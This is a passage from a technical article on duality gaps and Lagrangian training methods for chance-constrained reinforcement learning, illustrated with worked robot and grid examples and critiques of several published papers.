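| Required safety | Best single policy | Return | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.81 | B | 4 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.90 | B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.91 | C | 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.00 | C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

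In a real problem the designer can't list every policy, but the output of the relaxation still limits the gap. Suppose a policy π maximises the Lagrangian at price λ and is feasible. The dual value is then at most V(π) + λ(S(π) − (1 − δ)), and the constrained optimum is at least V(π), so

$$D-V^{*}\;\le\;\lambda\,\big(S(\pi)-(1-\delta)\big).$$

The duality gap is at most the multiplier λ times the amount by which π exceeds the required safety. For C at λ = 40, this bound is 40 × 0.10 = 4, while the true gap is 2. The bound also limits how much return the designer loses by using π. If the relaxation finds a policy that exceeds the required safety by only 0.001 at the same λ, the loss is at most 0.04, so there is little reason to randomize between policies.

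### When the policy cannot remember a violation

Suppose a robot reaches the same junction twice in an episode. Each time it can take a risky route, which earns 1 and leads through an unsafe state with probability 0.5, or a cautious route, which earns 0 and is always safe. The two risks are independent, the episode continues after a violation, and the robot must avoid unsafe states for the whole episode with probability at least 0.64. The junction looks the same whether or not the robot has already been in an unsafe state, so a memoryless policy can't react to a violation.

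Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a memoryless policy takes the risky route at the first and second visit. Its return is q₁ + q₂ and its safety is

$$S=\Big(1-\frac{q_1}{2}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{q_2}{2}\Big).$$

For a given return, the sum of the two factors is fixed, and their product is largest when they are equal. Setting (1 − q/2)² = 0.64 gives 1 − q/2 = 0.8, so q = 0.4. The best memoryless policy therefore takes the risk with probability 0.4 each time and earns 0.80.

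For the dual value, the Lagrangian is

$$L=q_1+q_2+\lambda\Big[\Big(1-\frac{q_1}{2}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{q_2}{2}\Big)-0.64\Big].$$

If q₂ is fixed, this is a straight line in q₁, so its maximum is at q₁ = 0 or q₁ = 1. The same is true of q₂. Only three cases remain:

- Never taking the risk gives 0.36λ.
- Taking it once gives 1 − 0.14λ.
- Taking it twice gives 2 − 0.39λ.

The maximum of the three Lagrangians is smallest where 0.36λ = 2 − 0.39λ, at λ = 2/0.75 = 8/3. There the maximum is 0.96, while the Lagrangian for taking the risk once is about 0.63. The dual value is therefore 0.96 and the gap is 0.16. The policy with q = 0.4 has a Lagrangian of 0.80 for every λ, so, like B, it is never the best choice.

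With the safety flag, the robot can take the risk at the first visit and take it again only if the first risk caused a violation. It earns 1 plus another 1 half of the time, or 1.5 on average, with a safety of 0.5. The Lagrangian is 1.5 − 0.14λ for this policy and 0.36λ for always being cautious. Both equal 1.08 at λ = 3, where taking the risk twice regardless gives only 0.83, so the dual value is 1.08. A feasible policy reaches this value by taking the first risk with probability 0.72 and then following the same rule. It earns 0.72 × 1.5 = 1.08 with a safety of 1 − 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64, so the gap is zero.

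The next table adds the policies that can't randomise, and those that randomise only by drawing a fixed sequence of routes before the start.

| What the policy can do | Constrained optimum | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one fixed sequence | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Randomise at each visit, no memory | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Draw a fixed sequence before the start | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Use the flag, no randomness | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
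| Use the flag and randomise at each visit | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 |

A duality gap of zero doesn't mean the policies are good. Drawing a fixed sequence closes the gap but earns 0.12 less than the policy with the flag. The dual value of 0.96 is an upper bound only for policies that ignore violations, and the policy with the flag exceeds it.

Many controllers plan a fixed sequence of actions and apply it whatever state the system reaches. Schmid and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that such planning may have a duality gap, and that randomising over sequences could remove it. Randomising removes the gap in this example, because 0.96 is the return from taking both risks with probability 0.48 and neither otherwise.

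The gap also depends on the failure limit δ and the number of visits n. For δ at most one half, the same calculation gives a value of 2n(1 − (1 − δ)^{1/n}) for the best memoryless policy, a dual value of nδ/(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) over memoryless policies, and an optimum of (n + 1)δ with the flag.

| Visits | Required safety | Best memoryless policy | Dual value, memoryless | Optimum with flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
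| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

A stricter limit makes the gap smaller in absolute terms, but the dual value is still a third higher than the best memoryless return with two visits, and five times as high with ten. A policy that fails on 1% of episodes can earn about 10 in each of those episodes by taking every risk, but a memoryless policy can't concentrate its risks this way.

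The extra return therefore comes from episodes that have already failed, and a designer may not want it. If the episode ends at the first violation instead, the second visit happens only after a safe first one, so the return is

$$q_1+\Big(1-\frac{q_1}{2}\Big)q_2=2(1-S).$$

If we plot return against safety, every policy now lies on one straight line. The constrained optimum and the dual value are both 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the duality gap disappears even for memoryless policies.

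### Why the theorem for expected costs does not apply

The theorem of Paternain and colleagues covers a chance constraint only with the safety flag, so it doesn't rule out the gap of 0.16. Without the flag, the memoryless policy that replaces a coin toss has the same visit frequencies but a different failure probability. In the junction example, the coin selects "always risky" with probability 0.48, while the matching memoryless policy takes the risk with probability 0.48 at each visit.

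The coin toss and the memoryless policy both have a return of 0.96 and average 0.48 unsafe states per episode. But the coin toss has a safety of 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.64, while the memoryless policy has a safety of 0.76² = 0.5776, which is too low to satisfy the constraint.

The joint constraint contains a product of two indicators, one for each visit. Let I₁ and I₂ be 1 if the corresponding visit causes no violation and 0 otherwise. Then

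$$\mathbb{E}[I_1I_2]=\mathbb{E}[I_1]\,\mathbb{E}[I_2]+\text{Cov}(I_1,I_2).$$

Visit frequencies determine the two averages, which are 0.76 in both cases, but not the covariance, which is 0.0624 for the coin toss and zero for the memoryless policy. The average of a sum has no covariance term, so if the constraint limited the average number of violations to 0.36, the coin toss and the memoryless policy would both earn 0.72 and there would be no gap.

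### A bound from the surrogate constraint

Chen and colleagues bound the gap for memoryless policies by comparing the chance constraint with its expected-cost surrogate. As described earlier, the surrogate requires an average share of safe steps of at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). Its best return is V_sur, and λ_sur is the price that attains its dual value. They show that the dual value of the chance-constrained problem has the same upper bound as its optimum:

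$$V_{\text{sur}}\;\le\;V^{*}\;\le\;D\;\le\;V_{\text{sur}}+\lambda_{\text{sur}}\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

The gap D − V\* is therefore at most λ_sur δT/(T + 1).

Only the upper bound on D is new. Replacing the safety probability with the average share of safe steps never lowers the Lagrangian, so D is at most the dual value of the relaxed surrogate, which requires an average share of at least 1 − δ. If the policies include every time-dependent memoryless policy and one of them is strictly feasible, this expected-cost problem has no duality gap, so its dual value equals its optimum, which has the same upper bound as before.

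In the junction example, the bound is too loose to be useful. An episode contains four states, the junction twice and the state after each choice, so T = 3. The surrogate allows 0.36 unsafe states on average. Each unsafe state adds 2 to the return, so V_sur is 0.72. One unsafe state changes the average share by 1/4, so λ_sur = 8. The bound on the gap is 8 × 0.36 × 3/4 = 2.16, but no policy can achieve a return above 2, and the true gap is 0.16.

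With a required safety of 0.99, the bound falls to 0.06 and the true gap to about 0.007. The bound is still uninformative if the best memoryless policy earns only 0.020. But if the robot also earned 100 per episode on either route, the gap would be at most 0.06 out of a total return of about 100. The bound is useful when δ is small and the reward at stake in avoiding violations is small compared with the total return.

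A designer can tighten the bound by averaging only over the states where a violation is possible. If there are k such states and avoiding one violation lowers the return by κ, the bound becomes κδ(k − 1). With k = 1 it is zero, because the probability of a violation is then the expectation of a single indicator, which is already an expected cost. With two visits it is 0.72 at a required safety of 0.64 and 0.02 at 0.99. With ten visits at 0.99 the bound is 0.18 and the true gap is 0.08. That gap is larger than the two-visit bound of 0.02, so at least part of the bound's growth with task length reflects growth in the gap itself.

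Chen and colleagues plotted the bound for their navigation experiments, calculating each value from the return of a trained policy. If that policy was only a local optimum, the plotted value may be lower than the true bound. They also did not measure V\* or D, so the experiments do not show how large the gap was.

### Policies with limited parameters

The results so far allow any action probabilities in each state. A real policy has a fixed number of parameters and can only approximate most of them. Paternain and colleagues call a class of policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a policy π_θ that satisfies

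$$\max_s\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral. Small errors can accumulate because a different action now leads to different states later. The paper shows that the occupation measures of π and π_θ differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total.

For one expected-cost constraint, this gives

$$V^{*}-\big(B_0+\lambda_\varepsilon B_1\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\le\;D_\theta\;\le\;V^{*},$$

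where D_θ is the dual value over the limited class and V\* is the optimum over all policies. B₀ and B₁ bound the rewards in the objective and the constraint, and λ_ε is the optimal price after a slight tightening of the constraint. The best feasible policy in the limited class satisfies the same two bounds, so the gap within that class is at most the error term.

The printed theorem divides by 1 − γ only once, which appears to be a mistake. Returns include a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that occupation measures leave out, so the paper's own lemma implies dividing by (1 − γ)². Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it takes a bad action, after which it earns nothing, and γ = 0.99. If every policy in the class takes the bad action with probability at least 0.0005 at each step, then ε = 0.001 and the best return is about 95.3 instead of 100. This loss of about 4.7 exceeds the printed bound of 0.1 but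 is within the corrected bound of 10.

A similar bound holds for a chance constraint if the policy has the safety flag and can randomise. Over n decisions, an error of ε in each can change the probability of any event by at most nε/2. With 20 decisions and ε = 0.001, the failure probability can change by one percentage point, which is the entire allowance when δ = 1%. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible return of an episode, the gap satisfies

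$$D_\theta-V_\theta^{*}\;\le\;\big(R+\lambda_\varepsilon\big)\frac{n\varepsilon}{2},$$

provided that some policy in the unrestricted class exceeds the required safety by more than nε/2. Here V_θ\* is the best return of a feasible policy in the limited class. The argument is to aim for a slightly safer policy, so that its approximation is still feasible. With R = 10 and λ_ε = 40, the 20-decision example gives a bound of 0.5.

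A larger network reduces ε only if its inputs and outputs let it get closer to the best policy. In the junction example, the best policy with the flag always takes the second risk after a violation and never takes it otherwise. A network without the flag has to take that risk with the same probability in both cases. The best value is 0.5, which gives ε = 1 however many neurons the network has.

A policy network's output can be just as restrictive. Paternain and colleagues point out that policy networks in the literature usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. With a bell-shaped distribution, such a policy has one preferred direction in each state, so it can't choose at random between passing a pillar on the left and on the right while avoiding the middle. Chen and colleagues used bell-shaped distributions with a fixed variance in their navigation experiments,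 so their bound on the gap doesn't strictly apply to those experiments.

Paternain and colleagues tested how a coarse policy class affects the duality gap on a grid with two bridges. The shorter route to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the robot had to avoid with probability 99%. When a shortest-path algorithm maximised the Lagrangian exactly, the measured gap nearly vanished. When they forced groups of neighbouring cells to share action probabilities, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the robot could not learn a successful policy. These results agree with the theory, but they come from a single small task.

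### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

A duality gap can also arise when the designer knows the transition probabilities only within a range and requires the policy to meet its constraint in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which memoryless policies have a positive gap. The constraint there is on a worst-case expected total, so the gap does not come from the product of safety indicators.

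In state s₀, one action keeps the agent in s₀. The other keeps it there with probability p and moves it to s₁ with probability 1 − p. The true p may be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. From s₁, every action leads back to s₀. The objective counts discounted visits to s₀, and the constraint requires a minimum number of discounted visits to s₁, with discount factor γ = 0.5.

Let u be the probability that the policy chooses the uncertain action, so that it moves from s₀ to s₁ with probability x = u(1 − p). Starting from s₀, the expected discounted visits are

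$$V_1=\frac{2x}{2+x}\quad\text{to } s_1,\qquad V_0=2-\frac{2x}{2+x}\quad\text{to } s_0 .$$

The worst cases for the constraint and the objective assume different values of p. The constraint's worst case is the lowest chance of moving, x = 0.25u, while the objective's is the highest, x = 0.75u.

Suppose the constraint requires a worst-case V₁ of at least 1/9. Solving 2x/(2 + x) = 1/9 gives x = 2/17, so u must be at least 4 × 2/17 = 8/17. The objective falls as u rises, so u = 8/17 is optimal. In the objective's worst case, x = 6/17, so the constrained optimum is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7.

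For the dual value, it helps to write the worst-case objective as a function of the worst-case constraint value c:

$$v(c)=2-\frac{3c}{1+c}.$$

This curve is convex, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints. The endpoints are u = 0, with c = 0 and a return of 2, and u = 1, with c = 2/9 and a return of 16/11. At c = 1/9, halfway between them, the line has a height of (2 + 16/11)/2 ≈ 1.727. This is the dual value, attained at a Lagrange multiplier of 27/11, and the duality gap is about 0.027.

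The paper's own numbers are wrong, because they require a worst-case V₁ of 1, while the highest value any policy can reach is 2/9. They also put the dual value below the constrained optimum, which weak duality rules out. The underlying claim is still correct, as the values above show. It matters for existing methods, since Ma and colleagues note that a 2022 algorithm by Wang and colleagues for this type of problem assumes strong duality.

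If p is known exactly, the curve becomes a straight line and the gap disappears. With a range from 0.45 to 0.55 and the same requirement, the gap is only about 0.004.

Uncertainty causes the gap because no single memoryless policy can match a coin toss for every p. Suppose a fair coin toss sets u to 0 or 1 before the start. The memoryless policy with the same visit frequencies has u = 8/17 (about 0.47) when p = 0.75 and u = 8/19 (about 0.42) when p = 0.25. The policy with u = 8/19 matches the coin toss on the worst-case objective, but its worst-case V₁ is 0.10, below the required 1/9. The policy with u = 8/17 meets the constraint but earns only 1.700.

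The coin toss has a worst-case V₁ of exactly 1/9 and a worst-case return of 1.727, so mixed policies close the gap in this example. More generally, the worst case for a mixed policy is never worse than the average of its components' worst cases, so the frontier is concave. Mixed policies therefore close the gap whenever a strictly feasible policy exists. Ma and colleagues mention that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 by using a different set of policies.

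*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses "strong duality" for a different result. It proves that, without a constraint, the best worst-case return is the same whether the designer fixes the policy first or an adversary fixes the transition probabilities first. One of its proofs finds a policy and a set of transition probabilities that are each the best response to the other. This doesn't contradict the gap in the two-state example, which comes from switching the order of choosing the policy and the Lagrange multiplier.

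The argument for mixed policies also covers a worst-case chance constraint, because it applies to safety probabilities as well as expected totals. However, the Lagrangian then adds the worst-case return to λ times the worst-case safety probability, and these two worst cases may occur under different transition probabilities. A standard robust recursion finds the worst case of a single total, so it can't maximise this sum directly.

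## What goes wrong in training, and what can be done about it?

Even when the duality gap is zero, training may end with a policy that falls short of the constrained optimum or isn't safe enough.

### Ties at the optimal price

When the duality gap is zero, every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ\*. An optimal policy is feasible, so its Lagrangian is at least V\*, which equals d(λ\*), the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies at λ\*. But a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at λ\* may not be optimal. In the earlier example, policies A and C both maximise it at a multiplier of 40, although A is unsafe and C is overcautious.

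*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the optimal Lagrange multipliers provide no information about the optimal policy. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must move to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

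In the Lagrangian, a step at the base has a reward of 1 and a step at each site has a reward equal to that site's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one site's multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other's, the best policy stays at that site forever. The optimal policy for the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian only if both multipliers are 1, but then every step has the same reward, so every other policy maximises it too.

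Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties between policies to be common. For any fixed multiplier, at least one deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian, but many constrained problems have only randomised solutions. In those problems, more than one policy must maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier.

In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy for the current Lagrange multipliers for 10 steps, updated the multipliers, and repeated this 1,000 times. The probability of staying at the first site kept jumping between 0 and 1. No single policy met the requirements, but the agent spent a third of its time at that site on average.

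They also trained a policy by gradient steps for 400,000 rounds and got a similar result. In one switch, the Lagrange multiplier passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy didn't change until around round 390,000 because it had to relearn how to behave at the new value. The multiplier kept rising during this delay, which made the temporary violations larger.

### Guarantees for an average of policies

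The guarantees of Chen and colleagues have the same limitation. They cover only averages over all rounds of the idealised loop, which nearly maximises the Lagrangian in each round. A loop that alternates between A and C satisfies both bounds, with an average return of 6 and an average safety of 0.90, but stopping it gives either A or C.

If the price starts at zero, their proof implies that the average expected return is at least

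$$V^{*}-\frac{\eta_\lambda(1-\delta)^2}{2}-\varepsilon$$

after any number of rounds, where η_λ is the learning rate of the price and ε is the error of the inner maximisation. This holds even after one round, because the first policy ignores safety and therefore has a high return.

The safety bound takes longer to become useful. Let Gₖ be 1 if the trajectory in round k is safe and 0 otherwise. Adding up the price updates over n rounds gives

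$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}G_k\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{\lambda_{\text{end}}-\lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta_\lambda n}.$$

In the navigation experiment, η_λ was 0.002, n was 250,000 and the average multiplier settled at about 20 for one of the methods. If the multiplier rose from 0 to 20, the last term is 0.04, so at least 91% of training episodes were safe, compared with a target of 95%.

This inequality depends only on the multiplier updates, so it also applies to the practical loop, which takes a single gradient step per round. It also shows why leaving out the early rounds helps. If the multiplier is the same at the start and end of a later stretch of training, the share of failures in that stretch is at most δ, however poor the policies are. The return bound requires the near-exact maximisation. Without it, the policies can be safe enough on average and still have very low returns.

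### Local saddle points

Chow and colleagues' algorithm finds a locally optimal policy at a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy's parameters raises the Lagrangian and no change to the Lagrange multiplier lowers it. This policy is feasible, but a very different one may be much better.

Some problems have no local saddle point. In the junction example from the previous section, the best memoryless policy takes the risky route with probability 0.4 at each of two visits. With a multiplier of 2.5, the Lagrangian's gradient is zero at this policy, and changing one probability alone has no effect on the Lagrangian. But raising or lowering both by h increases it by 0.625h². Gradient ascent therefore moves away from this policy, towards always or never taking the risky route. A proof of convergence to a saddle point has to assume that one exists.

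### Drawing a saved policy for each episode

If the designer saves policies during training and draws one at random before each episode, the expected return and safety equal the averages over the saved policies. A guarantee for those averages therefore also holds for this randomized policy, which the designer can deploy. Randomizing does not improve the saved policies, so it doesn't help if training found only poor local solutions.

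The agent has to follow the drawn policy for the whole episode. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write the average as a formula over policies and suggest drawing each action from it. If this means averaging the action probabilities in each state, it fails in their own example. To spend a third of its time in each place, the agent can use base-seeking policies two thirds of the time and, for each site, a policy of staying there one sixth of the time. Averaging the action probabilities with these weights gives a policy that stays at a site with probability 1/6 per step. The agent then spends 45% of its time at the base and 27% at each site, which is less than the required third.

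Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store the whole sequence of policies. Chen and colleagues' Lunar Lander network, with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, has about 125,000 parameters, so 250,000 copies would take up about 125 gigabytes. But two policies are enough for one constraint, so the designer can keep one policy that is safer than required and one that is less safe, then use new trajectories to set the probability of using each.

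A single network can also represent both policies if it receives the result of the draw as an input. Lu and Yi's definition of a policy allows this, since their policies can depend on parameters of the trajectory as well as on the state. The final statistical check should include the draw, so that each test trajectory comes from the mixed policy.

### Giving the price to the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid storing policies by training one policy that takes the Lagrange multiplier λ as an input. During training, the policy learns to maximise the Lagrangian for many sampled combinations of state and λ. After training, the algorithm keeps updating λ while the agent works, and the policy responds to each new value without relearning. This removes the delay of 8,000 rounds in the earlier experiment.

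The multiplier then keeps a record of past shortfalls, rising while the agent is below a requirement and falling while the agent is above it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability 1, and that the average return is within η_λB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the difference between a single reward and its required level. The proof assumes that the learned policy is optimal for every value of the multiplier, that at least one policy exceeds every requirement, and that the observed averages are unbiased.

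The method was tested on a task where an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, respectively, in four regions of a 10 × 10 square. After a million training iterations, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps each met these requirements. The task had no other objective, so the test shows only that the method can satisfy constraints.

For a chance constraint, the multiplier λ would change after each episode according to whether the episode was safe. The guarantee then covers the share of failures over many episodes but gives little assurance about the next one. Suppose the designer deploys A and C this way with a required safety of 0.90, an initial λ of 0 and η_λ = 1. A failure raises λ by 0.9 and a safe episode lowers it by 0.1, so under A, λ rises by about 0.1 per episode. λ takes about 400 episodes to reach 40, and A fails in about 80 of them, twice as many as the limit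 allows. Starting λ at 40 avoids this, but the agent still takes more risk after a series of safe episodes.

### Damping the price

The oscillations have a simple mechanical explanation. Let x be the probability of drawing A before an episode, and suppose training adjusts x by gradient steps. If the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous,

$$\dot x = 8-0.2\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha(0.2x-0.1),$$

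where α is the learning rate of the price. Combining the two equations gives

$$\ddot x=-0.04\,\alpha\,(x-0.5).$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so x swings around the correct value of 0.5 and never settles.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the usual update of the Lagrange multiplier as integral control, because the multiplier adds up past violations. In one of their tasks, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. They add a proportional term, based on the current violation, and a derivative term, based on how fast the violation is changing. The result is PID control, a standard engineering method.

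With a proportional term of strength β, the equation becomes

$$\ddot x=-0.04\,\alpha\,(x-0.5)-0.04\,\beta\,\dot x .$$

The new proportional term damps the oscillation, so x settles at 0.5. Proportional control works if the policy class contains the right compromise and the policy changes gradually. If each round jumps to the best policy for the current multiplier, it still switches between A and C. The derivative term corrects for expected changes, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it can make training unstable.

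Augmented Lagrangians, which go back to work by Hestenes and Powell in 1969, add a quadratic penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian:

$$L_c(\pi,\lambda)=L(\pi,\lambda)-\frac c2\big(S(\pi)-(1-\delta)\big)^2 .$$

(For an inequality constraint, the penalty applies in this form up to a safety margin of λ/c.) The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

$$\nabla L_c=\nabla V+\Big[\lambda-c\big(S-(1-\delta)\big)\Big]\nabla S .$$

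The expression in square brackets is a multiplier with a proportional correction. If β = c, the penalty method and the method of Stooke and colleagues follow the same equations in continuous time, apart from the multiplier's initial value. Stooke and colleagues argue that their method avoids an extra term that the penalty adds to the damping, but this term appears only because λ denotes the integral part of the multiplier in one method and the whole multiplier in the other. Practical versions can still differ, for example in how they keep the multiplier above zero.

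Both methods can stabilise solutions that the ordinary Lagrangian misses. In the junction example, the policy that takes the risk with probability 0.4 becomes a local maximum of L_c at λ = 2.5 once c exceeds about 1.95. With c = 4 it is the best memoryless policy overall, with a value of 0.80, so the duality gap of 0.16 disappears without mixing. However, the squared safety probability is not an average over trajectories, so the backward recursion no longer applies.

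The experimental evidence for PID control is mixed. Stooke and colleagues report the best results up to that time on the Safety Gym benchmark. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method based on an enlarged state, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method (TRPO-Lagrangian), even after considerable tuning. The next table shows the results from *Saute RL* during training on the Car Goal task.

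| Method | Average task score | Average safety cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID control of the price | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté RL | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID control lowered the average cost but raised the 99% quantile of the cost. Both Lagrangian methods constrain the average cost, so damping the Lagrange multiplier doesn't necessarily reduce the cost of the worst episodes.

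A chance constraint makes proportional control harder because the algorithm has to estimate the current failure probability from sampled episodes. With a failure limit of δ = 1% and 100 episodes per update, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about one percentage point, as large as the limit itself. A strong proportional term would pass this noise on to the Lagrange multiplier.

### Tightening the limit

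*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) shrinks the safe set used in training. For example, a controller for a reactor with a temperature limit of 80 °C might train with a limit of 78 °C, a "backoff" of two degrees. Larger backoffs make the policy safer but usually reduce its return, so the method searches for the smallest backoffs that satisfy a joint chance constraint with a chosen confidence level. The designer can combine this method with a Lagrangian one.

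Tightening the constraints corrects small violations that remain after training, but it does not break a tie between very different policies. If the designer raises the required safety probability for A and C from 0.90 to 0.95, the same two policies still tie at a Lagrange multiplier of 40.

### Rectified policy optimisation

A method that never computes a price does not depend on strong duality. Ma and colleagues propose one for the uncertain transition probabilities of the previous section. Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, or RRPO, estimates the worst-case return and worst-case constraint values of the current policy, and then does one of three things:

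- If a constraint falls short by more than a set tolerance, it improves that constraint and ignores the return.
- If the constraints hold but the return is more than the tolerance below a stored threshold, it improves the return.
- If both are good enough, it saves the policy and sets the threshold to that policy's return.

The published pseudocode seems to omit a step. Its last case changes the threshold but not the policy, so the same policy would pass again in the next round and the algorithm would stop improving. A working version needs to either update the policy in that case or set the threshold above the current return by more than the tolerance.

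RRPO adapts CRPO, a 2021 algorithm by Xu and colleagues that also alternates between improving the return and reducing constraint violations. CRPO draws its final policy at random from those found during training. RRPO instead returns the best policy it saved, which avoids a guarantee that covers only an average of policies.

After T rounds, RRPO's expected loss of return and its tolerance are both of order 1/√T plus an error proportional to c, the largest difference between any two models in the uncertainty set. More training cannot remove the error proportional to c. An earlier version of the paper left this error out, and Ma and colleagues corrected the mistake after a public discussion of the proof. In one standard case, the number of samples needed for an accuracy of ε grows as 1/ε⁴.

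RRPO limits worst-case expected totals, and adding the safety flag to the state turns a failure probability into such a total. The tolerance then has to be much smaller than δ, which requires many more samples. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability. A perfectly safe policy doesn't meet this assumption because, with the flag in the state, it never visits the states that follow a violation. Starting some training runs in those states would satisfy the assumption but would also change the failure probability that the algorithm measures.

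Ma and colleagues trained policies in a 4 × 6 grid where the agent didn't slip, then tested them with slipping. RRPO learned a longer route that stayed safe, while CRPO learned the shortest route, which could break the safety limit when the agent slipped. In a task where a car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO had a much lower safety cost than CRPO after gravity increased. These tests provide little evidence about duality because RRPO is designed for uncertain models and CRPO isn't.

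A more relevant test used a simulated running robot. RRPO achieved a higher reward than a robust Lagrangian method within the same energy limit, while a method without the constraint achieved the highest reward but exceeded the limit. Ma and colleagues did not measure the duality gap in this task, so something other than the gap may explain RRPO's advantage over the Lagrangian method.

### McMahan's approximation algorithm

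*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) also avoids Lagrange multipliers, but its algorithm requires known transition probabilities. The algorithm can find deterministic policies, which are hard to optimise even in very small tasks.

Suppose each episode starts at one of three junctions with equal probability, and each has a risky route and a safe route that earns nothing. At the first junction, the risky route earns 10 and fails with probability 3%. At each of the other two, it earns 6 and fails with probability 2%. The average failure probability must be at most 4/3%.

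The best deterministic policy takes the risk at the second and third junctions and earns 4 on average. No Lagrange multiplier produces this policy, because the first junction has the highest reward per unit of risk. With a multiplier between 300 and 333, the best policy takes the risk only at the first junction and earns 3.33. Below 300, it takes every risk and exceeds the limit. Choosing which risks to take within a fixed total is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A randomised policy avoids this difficulty. It always takes the first risk, takes one of the others half the time, and earns 4.33 on average.

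McMahan's algorithm gives each state an allowance b of failure probability. The policy chooses an action and divides its allowance among the possible next states s′, such that

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\;\le\;b .$$

With an allowance of 4% and two equally likely next states, the algorithm can allow 8% in one and nothing in the other. Dividing the allowance this way turns a constraint on the whole trajectory into one for each step. Choosing the division is a knapsack problem, so the algorithm handles the next states one at a time and rounds the running total to a grid. It relaxes the limit slightly so that rounding never excludes a feasible choice.

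The resulting policy has a return at least as high as the best feasible policy's, and its failure probability is at most δ + ε. (For a cost budget, the total cost can also exceed the budget by up to ε before the trajectory counts as a failure.) A designer who can't accept a failure probability above δ can run the algorithm with a limit of δ − ε. The return is then at least the optimum for the stricter limit, which may be lower than the optimum for δ.

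The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε, but the published bound is very large. For one chance constraint, it is proportional to H⁷S⁶A/ε³, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states including any record of past costs, and A the number of actions. With 20 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.001, that expression is about 5 × 10³⁰. The actual time may be shorter, but the bound does not show that the method is practical.

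Allowing the small violation makes an efficient algorithm possible. With two or more constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by McMahan and Zhu, shows that relaxing only the return doesn't help when the cost must stay within its budget at all times, because finding any non-trivial approximately optimal policy is still NP-hard. McMahan also proves that if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, it is NP-hard to find a policy that violates them by at most ε.

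McMahan adds that randomised policies remain hard to compute for every type of constraint except expected cost. For chance constraints, this hardness applies to general cost budgets, where the number of possible running totals can grow exponentially. The joint constraint with a known finite model is an exception, because the policy only needs the safety flag as memory, and the linear programs of Schmid and colleagues find an exact randomised solution in polynomial time.

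### Choosing between two actions

In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use a policy that randomises within each state. It outputs two actions and chooses between them with a biased coin, and both the actions and the bias depend on the state.

Two actions are enough for the same reason that two policies are enough in a mixture. In each state, the value and safety of an action take the place of a policy's return and safety.

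Such a policy avoids the restriction of bell-shaped action distributions described in the previous section, but it doesn't stop the price from oscillating.

The constraint requires that, from every safe state, the next T states all be safe with probability at least 1 − α, rather than setting one limit for the whole episode. A robot that returns to the safe set after a violation must meet the requirement again, so it can't ignore safety for the rest of the episode. But the guarantee weakens over longer runs. With α = 5%, it is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for ten consecutive periods of T steps.

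Shen and colleagues prove that an optimal policy of this form exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and trajectories almost never end up exactly on the boundary of the safe set. For training, they replace the chance constraint with a conservative limit on expected cost and adapt the CPO algorithm from the section on surrogates. They report that the two-action policy improved the performance of existing algorithms on Safety Gym under the same safety limits. Because those limits apply to the surrogate, the comparison doesn't show how close the policies are to the optimum of the chance-constrained problem.

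### Randomising a single high-stakes run

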